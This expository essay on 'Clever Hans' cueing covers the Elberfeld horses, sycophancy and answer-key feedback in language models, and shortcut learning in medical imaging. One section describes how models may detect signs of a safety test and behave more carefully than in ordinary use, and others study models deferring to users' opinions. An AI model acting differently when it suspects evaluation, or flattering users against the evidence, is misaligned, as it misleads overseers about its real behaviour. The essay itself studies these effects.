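This kind of agreement includes wrong answers that the model would have given without being told the user's belief. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore counts an answer as *sycophantic*, meaning that it defers to the user, only if the stated belief changed it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly with the options in either order, and counts how many it gets wrong when the prompt includes a wrong opinion.

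Changing an answer because of an opinion is not always a mistake, since the user may know something. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60 per cent and option B 40 per cent. The user is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions and says B. The odds of A to B become

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.375

so B now has a probability of about 73 per cent and the model should switch. If it had started with 95 per cent for A, the same opinion would have reduced this only to about 83 per cent, and it should have kept its answer. An opinion from somebody who is right half the time should change nothing.

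A sensible listener should give more weight to people who know more, but *When Truth Is Overridden* found that whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced made little difference, at most 4.4 points for any model. This is hard to explain if the models were treating the user's opinion as evidence, although they may have had good reason to distrust an unsupported claim of expertise.

*BASIL* (2025) compares three prompts to separate a model's response to an opinion as evidence from its deference to the user. The first contains no opinion, the second gives the opinion of an unspecified third person, and the third attributes the same opinion to the user. The second prompt shows how far the model shifts when it is given only the fact that somebody holds the opinion. If it shifts further for the user, the difference needs another explanation, unless the model has evidence that the user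 is better informed. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), *BASIL* found that models shifted further towards users' beliefs than rational inference would justify.

Newer models vary widely in how they respond to pressure from the user, and testing only one kind of pressure gives a poor picture of them. Huang and Zhang asked models to judge 240 short moral stories, then replayed each conversation with an added line from the user. In one version the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and in another the user cautiously disputed the answer without proposing a different one. The table gives the net switch rates of four models in percentage points.

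| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the firmness ranking under stated opinions had almost no relation to the ranking under bare disputes (average correlation −0.01). A tester who used only one of these tests could conclude that Sonnet 4.6 was firm or that GPT-5 mini was, depending on the test. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed under either.

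The stories have no agreed right answers, so these switches cannot be called errors. Huang and Zhang also had each model judge each story 21 times beforehand, which shows how settled its verdict was. The stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where the model's own verdicts were divided than where all 21 agreed. A rational listener would also give way more often on questions it found difficult. Sonnet 5's behavior is harder to defend, because it changed its verdict 17.5 points more often than in the control even on stories where all 21 verdicts had agreed. An unsupported opinion from a stranger is weak evidence against a verdict the model gave all 21 times, even though that consistency does not prove complete certainty.

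### "Wrong, try again"

Calls of "Wrong!" helped Hans find the right cloth, and a questioner who knows the answers can help a language model in the same way. Each "wrong" rules out an option, and silence after a right answer is a cue to stop.

With four options, a guesser who knows nothing and never repeats a guess will reach these scores:

| Tries allowed | Guesser who knows nothing | Guesser who knows 40% of the answers |
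|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Early claims that language models could correct their own reasoning often depended on this kind of help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models with up to two rounds of correction. In one condition, they used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model got no such help and could keep or change its answer. The table shows unaided accuracy after one round.

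| Model and test | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-3.5 missed 24.2 per cent of the common-sense questions, which have five options each. Two blind guesses among the four remaining options would have corrected half of those misses and raised its score to 87.9 per cent, so most of the improvement to 89.7 per cent needs no reasoning. Blind guessing cannot explain the gain in mathematics, where the answer could be any number. There the answer key helped by preventing the model from changing answers that were already right.

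Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, varied how much feedback revealed about GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It solved 16 of 100 problems at the first attempt, and nearly 40 with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a program that checked every colouring correctly. It made no significant difference whether the program listed every mistake, named one, or reported only that the colouring was wrong.

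This suggested that the extra attempts mattered more than the advice. The researchers therefore asked for 15 separate answers to each problem, without feedback, and used the program to pick out any correct one. The score was again 40 per cent. When GPT-4 checked its own colourings instead, it solved only one problem. It had produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 conversations, but had not identified it as correct.

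The comparison with separate answers has to be run as an experiment rather than calculated from the average success rate. If every problem had the same 16 per cent chance of success on each attempt, 15 independent attempts would solve about 93 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.84¹⁵). The real figure was much lower because some problems were nearly always too hard, so the calculation would have made the feedback look harmful.

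Stechly and colleagues also gave GPT-4 false feedback, complaining about a connection that was coloured correctly. The model changed the colours as requested 94 per cent of the time, the same rate as for true complaints about a single mistake.

The problem persists in later models. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) let models and people revise their first answers without new information. On a four-option mathematics test, people improved from 83.0 to 88.0 per cent on average, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8 to 95.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.9 to 81.5. In general, the models' revisions did no better than a fresh attempt, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. When the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, some models corrected more of them than a random reshuffle would have, and others corrected fewer.

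Informed feedback still produces large gains on tests with few options. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a correction method that told a small Llama model whenever it was wrong raised its score on GPQA, a four-option science test, from 20 to 63 per cent. On AIME, a mathematics competition where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, it raised the score only from 7 to 12 per cent. Guessing would produce this contrast, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Another method with the same information reached only 22 per cent on GPQA, and a model gains nothing from being told it is wrong if it then repeats the same answer.

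*Sham feedback* separates the effect of a message from the information in it. The tester sends the same message whether or not the answer was right, so the message gives no information about the answer. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) used this design on a chemistry model at three stages of its training. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, telling the model it was "wrong" lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points at the earliest stage and by 8.7 to 9.2 at the last. At the last stage, the model was right 41.1 per cent of the time after a neutral review, so being told it was wrong reduced its correct answers by more than a fifth. Telling it that it was "correct" raised accuracy by less than a point.

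Some newer models respond to an uninformative objection by checking their work. In their arithmetic test, Huang and Zhang challenged both right and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, with a gap of 65 percentage points when the user cautiously disputed the answer. It wrote out a new calculation in 15 per cent of its replies without pressure, and in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six polite challenges. Most of the calculations under those four challenges ended with the right answer. The user had given no information about whether the original answer was right, so the model made these corrections by itself.

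Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite answer, usually without showing any calculation. A tester who objected only to mistakes would have seen both models improve and might have concluded that both could correct themselves.

### Signs that a request is a test

A request can also reveal what the tester is looking for. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model will delete files without permission. If the prompt mentions an evaluation, or the files have names like "dummy1", the model may detect the test and behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test of this kind has almost all the information it needs to pass.

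To measure whether signs of a test change a model's behaviour, researchers can write two versions of each request that ask for the same action with the same permissions and consequences, but include those signs in only one. They also need a third version with an irrelevant change of the same length, since models sometimes react to any change of wording. In an invented example, a model deletes files in 12 per cent of the ordinary versions, 11 per cent of those with the irrelevant change and 3 per cent of those with signs of a test. The signs would then account for a drop of about eight percentage points, measured against the versions with the irrelevant change.

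Young's hint about the automatic grader mixed two cues by telling the model that the question was part of an evaluation and which option the grader expected. Nearly half the answers moved to that option, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word "evaluation" from the effect of naming the option. A version that mentioned the grader without naming an option would have separated them.

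Huang and Zhang measured the effect of the answer format, a common mark of a test. They kept the moral story, the model's earlier verdict and the user's line the same, and asked for the new verdict either as a free reply or in an exam-like format, with yes-or-no or lettered options. The restricted formats weakened the effect of a bare dispute more than the effect of a stated opinion. The models' rankings agreed fairly well between formats for stated opinions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, but less well for bare disputes, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.63.

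This shows that an exam-like format can change which models appear to give in to pressure, but not that the models had recognised a test. Under pressure, they also tended to answer "no" more often however the researchers phrased the question, and this tendency could change the rankings even if no model suspected a test. The study varied the format for reasons unrelated to test recognition, and we cannot tell from the models' visible replies which explanation is right.

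### A protocol for a session with a model

The following procedure covers these channels without special equipment. It assumes questions with definite answers, such as a four-option test.

1. Write every prompt before seeing any of the model's answers, including the follow-up messages, the number of tries and the rule for stopping. A tester who writes the second message after reading a wrong answer will tend to write a helpful one.
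2. Give the session to a program or to a person who has neither the answer key nor the expertise to work out the answers. Somebody else scores the transcripts afterwards.
3. Replay each conversation from the model's first answer with no added line, with the right option suggested, and with a wrong option suggested. Report the net switch rates separately for answers that were right and wrong at the start.
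4. For tests of self-correction, choose at random between "That is wrong, try again" and "Please check your answer", whatever the model has answered. In a separate set of trials, give truthful feedback from the key, and compare the result with the same number of fresh attempts scored by the same key.
5. Repeat part of the session with the marks of a test removed, for instance by asking for free replies instead of letters and leaving out any mention of grading.

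## When an involuntary cue survives the controls

When a control fails, the subject usually looks more capable than it is. Pfungst kept the answers from the questioner and later blocked the horse's view, but at first both precautions sometimes failed to block the cue. He recorded the awkward results along with the others, so we can estimate how often the precautions failed.

In the calendar test, Hans got four weekdays right with his keeper present. All four dates were little more than a week from the day of the experiment, and the keeper said he had known the answers. Pfungst writes that when the questioner moved on to more distant dates, neither the keeper nor Hans could give the right weekday.

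The score alone would not have revealed this leak, because a horse that picked weekdays at random would get four or more of 14 dates right about one time in eight. Pfungst noticed the leak because the right answers were the ones the keeper knew. But he inferred this after seeing the results, and he does not report asking about nearby dates again with the keeper away.

Two people can also supply the signal between them, even if the questioner does not know the answer. Schillings once went into the stall with a companion who had never worked with Hans, and asked the companion to think of numbers between 1 and 20. Schillings told the horse to tap them and tried to keep his own mind passive. Hans tapped the right numbers, which astonished both men. Schillings had started the horse by bending forward, and the companion had stopped it by moving his head.

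Pfungst was once the companion, before he knew the explanation. Hans got one of Pfungst's five numbers right, one wrong, and three too high by one tap. Pfungst attributed this to chance and realised only later that the near misses were also evidence. When he later asked the questions while Hahn thought of the numbers, Hans got only two of 12 right. He tapped too many times in the other ten trials, once 21 times instead of 2, apparently because he was now used to Pfungst and was waiting for him to move.

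The same person can give away the answer in one trial and not in the next. Pfungst once whispered a number to Hans and stayed close to von Osten, who then asked the horse for it. Hans answered wrongly while Pfungst was not thinking hard about the number, and correctly as soon as Pfungst concentrated on it. A control that works in a few trial runs may therefore still fail later.

Cues from bystanders may explain why, in the September commission's five trials with a number that von Osten had not heard, Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of the result of von Osten's calculation. Schillings gave Hans the number while von Osten was in the house with a member of the commission, and left before von Osten came back, so the two men did not meet. But nobody kept the number from the people who stayed in the yard. If Hans was following them, he would tap that number. The commission's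 report nevertheless listed this series among its precautions, as one in which the questioner did not know the answers.

### A slate and a pair of small blinders

Von Osten thought Hans would not tolerate blinders, so he first proposed hiding the questioner's face behind a slate. Hans answered correctly when Pfungst held the slate in front of his own face, but got every answer wrong when somebody else held it there. Raising a placard could stop the horse's tapping just as raising the head did, so the slate probably moved with Pfungst when he held it, replacing the hidden movement of his head with an even more visible one.

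Next, von Osten fastened a kind of bolster to the right side of the horse's head, with uncertain results. General Zobel had already written in a newspaper that Hans still answered correctly with his right eye covered, and Pfungst thought the covering must have been the same bolster. Von Osten finally agreed to blinders, but they were small and stuck out at a wide angle because he had cut the straps, so they covered only the rear part of the horse's field of view. The counts of right answers below are calculated from Pfungst's percentages.

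| Whether Hans saw the questioner | Trials | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Undecided | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| Seen | 44 | 36 (82%) |

Von Osten counted the undecided trials as trials without sight, which gives 34 right answers in 64, the 53 per cent mentioned earlier. Hans got 50 per cent right in Schillings's own tests with the small blinders, and a Berlin newspaper reported in December 1904 that he still answered correctly with blinders on.

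The undecided trials were probably a mixture, with Hans seeing the questioner in some and not in others. If λ is the share in which he saw him, the expected score is

0.72 = 0.82λ + 0.24(1 − λ)

so

λ = (0.72 − 0.24) / (0.82 − 0.24) ≈ 0.83

On this estimate, Hans saw the questioner in about 32 of the 39 undecided trials. The calculation assumes that he saw either the whole movement or none of it, that the problems were equally hard in all three groups, and that he did as well in each kind of undecided trial as in the corresponding clear ones. The estimate is also rough because there were so few trials. Allowing only for chance in the 39 undecided trials, he could have seen the questioner in anywhere from just over half of them to all of them.

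Hans may also have seen the questioner in some of the trials that Pfungst recorded as "not seen". With the large blinders, Hans got only 6 per cent right when he certainly could not see the questioner. If 6 per cent is the true score without sight, Hans saw the questioner in about six of the 25 "not seen" trials with the small blinders and in about 34 of the undecided ones. The evidence for those six is weak, because luck alone would make the small blinders look this much worse about one time in 20.

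A middling score under a control can mean either that the subject has some ability or that the control sometimes fails to block the cue. Tightening the control helps distinguish the two. If Hans had been able to work out half the answers without seeing anyone, he should still have got about half right with larger blinders.

### Why careful testers still give the answer away

It is safer for the tester not to know the answer than to know it and promise to be careful or try not to think about it. Wanting to be fair does not remove the tension whose release made the questioners' heads jerk. Stumpf reports that even after Pfungst had discovered the movement, it still came, whether he willed it or not, when he ignored it and concentrated on the number.

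Pfungst learned to control his own movements, which his laboratory volunteers could hardly do. It took practice, and he could tell from the horse's reactions when he had failed. Even with practice, he could judge the size of a deliberate jerk only after making it.

Involuntary movements also interfered with Pfungst's test of whether Hans was using his ears. When people called out "Halt" or "Wrong" while Hans was tapping, they interrupted him in seven of 21 attempts. Pfungst suspected that they moved slightly as they shouted, and that Hans was reacting to the sight of this. After Pfungst had learned to shout without moving, his calls had no effect.

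Knowing about the cue does not make it easy to see in somebody else. After the investigation, Schillings told many visitors what kind of movement to look for in von Osten. According to Stumpf, they kept reporting that they could not find any signal. Some people who had questioned Hans successfully still doubted the explanation when Pfungst wrote his book. An honest tester's assurance that he gave no sign is therefore weak evidence, even if he knows what the sign would be.

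### The blind horse of Elberfeld

Karl Krall, a rich jeweller from the German town of Elberfeld, never accepted Pfungst's explanation. He inherited Hans when von Osten died in 1909, and taught other horses by similar methods. According to Vezzani (2013), in *The Elberfeld Horses*, Krall claimed that a stallion named Muhamed could add and subtract after 13 days and multiply and divide after 20. He also claimed that Muhamed and another stallion, Zarif, then learned to spell and to find roots in a few seconds. Krall described this work in a book of more than 500 pages in 1912. The psychologist Édouard Claparède called its publication the most sensational event ever in animal psychology, and the following year 24 scientists signed a protest against the spread of Krall's theory.

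The defenders' most interesting evidence was another stallion, Berto. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck visited the stable and described him in a chapter called *The Elberfeld Horses* (1914). He reported that Berto was completely blind, had no sense of smell, and after only a few months of training could do small additions and subtractions as well as many children. If Berto was blind, he could not have been watching anybody's head. An encyclopedia article, also called *Elberfeld Horses*, repeats this argument but names Hänschen, Krall's Shetland pony, as the blind horse.

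Berto was blind, so he could not have seen a nod, but he could still have heard or felt a cue. A person standing near him might have shifted a foot, breathed differently or touched the wooden partition when the count was complete. Hans's indifference to shouting is weak evidence about Berto, because a blind horse has more reason to attend to sounds. Some of Krall's supporters proposed telepathy as an explanation for the horses' performances, and Maeterlinck was already convinced when he arrived in Elberfeld that it was the only acceptable one. But ruling out sight does not justify inferring telepathy when the horse could still have used hearing or touch.

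Krall refused all three of Pfungst's requests to study the horses. Critics asked for trials in which nobody present knew the answer. Krall ran a few of these and admitted in his book that they had largely failed. This is strong evidence against his claims, since he wanted the horses to succeed and any leak of the answer would have helped them.

Some of Krall's supporters reported successes, usually under poor conditions. In one of the better tests, Maeterlinck was apparently alone with the horses when he drew three cards without looking at them and set them in front of each animal. He said the horses tapped the correct sums. Claparède tested the horses in March 1913 while Krall was away, and they got almost everything wrong whether or not he knew the answers. His result is hard to interpret, because a horse that fails with an informed questioner may be refusing to perform. Krall replied that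 the horses did well only for visitors they liked.

Later that year a Danish conjurer, Faustinus Edelberg, examined the horses. He put a deliberate mistake in a fourth-root problem and became suspicious when the groom, Albert, spotted it immediately. He then found that Muhamed answered correctly only when the horse could see Albert, who could signal from outside the stable and even from a considerable distance. Muhamed began to tap when somebody asked a question and stopped when Albert shook his head slightly. Knowing this, Edelberg could make the horse give right or wrong answers at will. The cue was the same kind that Pfungst had found, except that Albert gave it on purpose.

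Finding such roots requires very little mathematics, so the grooms could have done it even if, as one of Krall's defenders had argued, they were no mathematicians. The cube root of 274,625, for example, ends in 5, because the cubes of the ten digits all end in different digits and the cube of 5 ends in 5. Its first digit is 6, because 274, the number in front of the last three digits, lies between the cubes of 6 and 7, which are 216 and 343. The root is 65, which Muhamed would tap as six with the left foot and five with the right. This method works only when the root is a whole number. Edelberg pointed out that reliable systems existed for square, cube and fifth roots.

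Vezzani thinks Albert's signals could also explain Maeterlinck's success with the cards. This would have required Albert to see the cards, and Vezzani gives no evidence that he could. The suggestion still shows why the list of people who know the answer has to include those outside the room.

Berto and Hänschen also failed when they could not perceive Albert, and Vezzani concludes that he almost certainly controlled them as well. This is likely, but the evidence is weaker than for Muhamed. Krall stopped the investigation when he heard what the conjurer had found, so Edelberg never identified Albert's signal to these two horses or produced it himself. Berto might also have failed because the absence of a familiar groom upset him. The best test would have kept Albert beside him and changed only whether Albert knew the answer.

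The zoologist Heinrich Ziegler was surprised that people believed a conjurer and fortune-teller over the scientists who had watched the horses and seen no signals. The psychologist Friedrich Schumann, who had taken part in the timing experiments with Hans, answered that a conjurer was better qualified than scholars to find out whether a groom was helping a horse. Claparède gradually came to believe that the animals were simply trained.

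### Filters, masks and second shortcuts

In machine learning, too, removing one cue can leave others. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do by looking at them. The researchers filtered the images to try to find what the networks were using. Some filters blurred out the fine detail, and others removed the broad areas of light and dark, leaving mainly edges. The networks could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that a person could hardly tell they were X-rays.

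If several parts of an image each carry enough information, removing any one of them will barely affect the prediction, so a researcher who filters them out one at a time may never find the source. Part of the explanation seems to lie outside the body, since Lotter found in 2024 that the technical settings used to take and process X-rays influenced the predictions of race. Like G-AUDIT's detectability score, these results show that the information is available, not that a model trained to recognise disease uses race as a shortcut.

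A mask can also reveal something about what it hides. Suppose the developers of the invented pneumonia classifier use a program to trace the lungs in each X-ray and fill the outline with black. Pneumonia can make the lower part of a lung so cloudy that the program classifies it as tissue outside the lung and makes the black shape too short. If this happens in 300 of the 500 images with pneumonia and 50 of the 500 without, a model that uses only the mask's shape will be right 75 per cent of the time. A model that uses only the portable machine as a cue would get the same score, so the developers could easily blame the machine instead of the mask.

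Researchers who mask the lungs in medical images can test whether the masks give away the label by training a model on the masks alone, drawn in black on a white background. If the model does better than chance, the masks contain information about the label. The researchers can then cover the same large rectangle in every image, or give each patient a mask traced from someone else's lungs, although that mask may leave part of the lung showing.

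The silence tests on dementia recordings may have had a similar problem. The joins between the silent stretches could reveal how long a speaker's pauses were, and pause length may itself be a symptom of dementia. But this cannot explain most of the result for the Pitt corpus, because accuracy on silence fell sharply after noise removal, which would have left the joins in place.

Correcting a model for one shortcut can also make it rely more on another, as may have happened with the knee X-ray models that seemed to detect beer drinking. Suppose the fruit grower's bruised apples were not only photographed in yellow light but also usually lay on a grey tray. If he retrains the last layer on a set balanced only for light, the weight of the tray rises, because the tray still helps. These invented results show what could happen:

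| Test pictures | Right before retraining | Right after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same light and trays as in training | 95% | 92% |
| Light reversed | 20% | 90% |
| Trays reversed | 70% | 25% |

If the grower repeats only the test with the light reversed, he will believe he has repaired the model. After every correction, he should repeat the tests for all the cues on his list, including those that seemed harmless before.

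In an April 2026 comparison of correction methods, Delzer and Bender explain why even a single known shortcut is hard to remove. Four of the five methods they compare need labels showing which images contain the cue. These include last-layer retraining and Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group of images the model handles worst, such as diseased patients without the cue. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that pattern, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. None of the four can use its labels to correct for an unlabelled cue.

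The few training images in which the cue and the right answer disagree may not help much, because a network can memorise them and keep using the cue for the rest. The researchers also need such images to choose between versions of a corrected model. Suppose they choose using 200 images, and the cue gives the wrong answer in only four. A model that follows the cue might get 98 per cent of the other 196 right and all four of these wrong, scoring 96 per cent overall. The researchers would then wrongly choose it over a model that gets 90 per cent right with or without the cue.

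Those four images alone are too few to judge the models reliably. In about one in four comparisons, a model that gets 60 per cent of such images right in the long run would tie with or beat one that gets 90 per cent right. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made choosing models and adjusting their settings unreliable. They point out that earlier studies often had plenty of these images at this stage, which made the correction methods look more practical than they are.

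Their most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not need labels for the cue. But Bender helped develop it, so an independent test would be valuable. Each image in their datasets also has a label for only one cue, so the study does not show whether correcting for that cue strengthens a second one.

### What a leaky test can still show

In the earlier example, the reading horse gets 95 per cent right, and the watching horse gets 10 per cent right when the questioner does not know the number. Suppose the answer leaks in some of these trials, and the watching horse gets 95 per cent of those right.

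| Share of trials that leak | One right answer favours the reading horse by | One wrong answer favours the watching horse by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If the horse can still detect the involuntary cue in half the trials, a right answer is only weak evidence that it can read, but a wrong answer is still strong evidence that it cannot. Adding more trials does not solve the problem, because the experimenter rarely knows how often the horse detects the cue. A horse that can read would give twenty right answers in a row, but so would a horse that only watches for the cue, if it can detect the cue every time.

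When a control may have let cues through, failure is therefore more informative than success. Hans's low score in the trials where the questioner did not know the answer includes four correct answers about weekdays that he probably got from the keeper. Removing them would lower his score further and strengthen Pfungst's case. The same reasoning applies to Krall's failed tests.

This holds only if the subject is willing to perform and the new conditions have not confused it, so failures need to be compared with matched trials in which the tester knows the answer. The remaining cue must also not suggest a wrong answer. If a horse can read but prefers to follow people, and somebody in the yard is thinking of the wrong number, the horse will tap that number and seem unable to read.

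Experimenters can also measure the leak directly, for example by asking the people who are supposed to be ignorant of the answer to guess it. In Pfungst's card test, the questioner and everyone else present could have written down a number before the horse began to tap. With ten equally common numbers, each person should get about four of 40 right. Ten or more right guesses would occur by luck only about once in 200 such series, and would suggest that the person had seen the cards or worked out their order. In a drug trial, doctors can guess who got the drug, but they should do so before they see who has improved, since they may otherwise guess correctly because the drug works. Guesses no better than chance don't guarantee that the test is sound, since the check covers only the people whom the experimenter thought to ask.

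Another check uses a subject that cannot have the ability. If it succeeds, the answer must be reaching it in some other way. For example, a person who can't see the card could sit in the horse's place and try to tap the number by watching the people in the yard. The model trained only on masks has the same role. So did the language models in a test of whether another model could read the attributes of fantasy people from them, as it supposedly did, when they had never been trained on those people. The substitute has to be at least as good as the real subject at detecting the cue. Busch would have been a poor choice, because he watched von Osten closely and saw nothing.

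A second control helps most if it works in a different way from the first. Suppose that keeping the answer from the people present fails in 20 per cent of trials, and so does a screen between them and the horse. If the failures are independent, both controls fail together in only 4 per cent of trials. The watching horse would then get about 13 per cent right, rather than the 27 per cent it would get under either control alone. A second screen with the same gap as the first would add nothing, because both would fail in the same trials. For Berto, whose blindness already ruled out visual signals, the second control would have been to make sure that neither Albert nor anyone else within earshot knew the sum.
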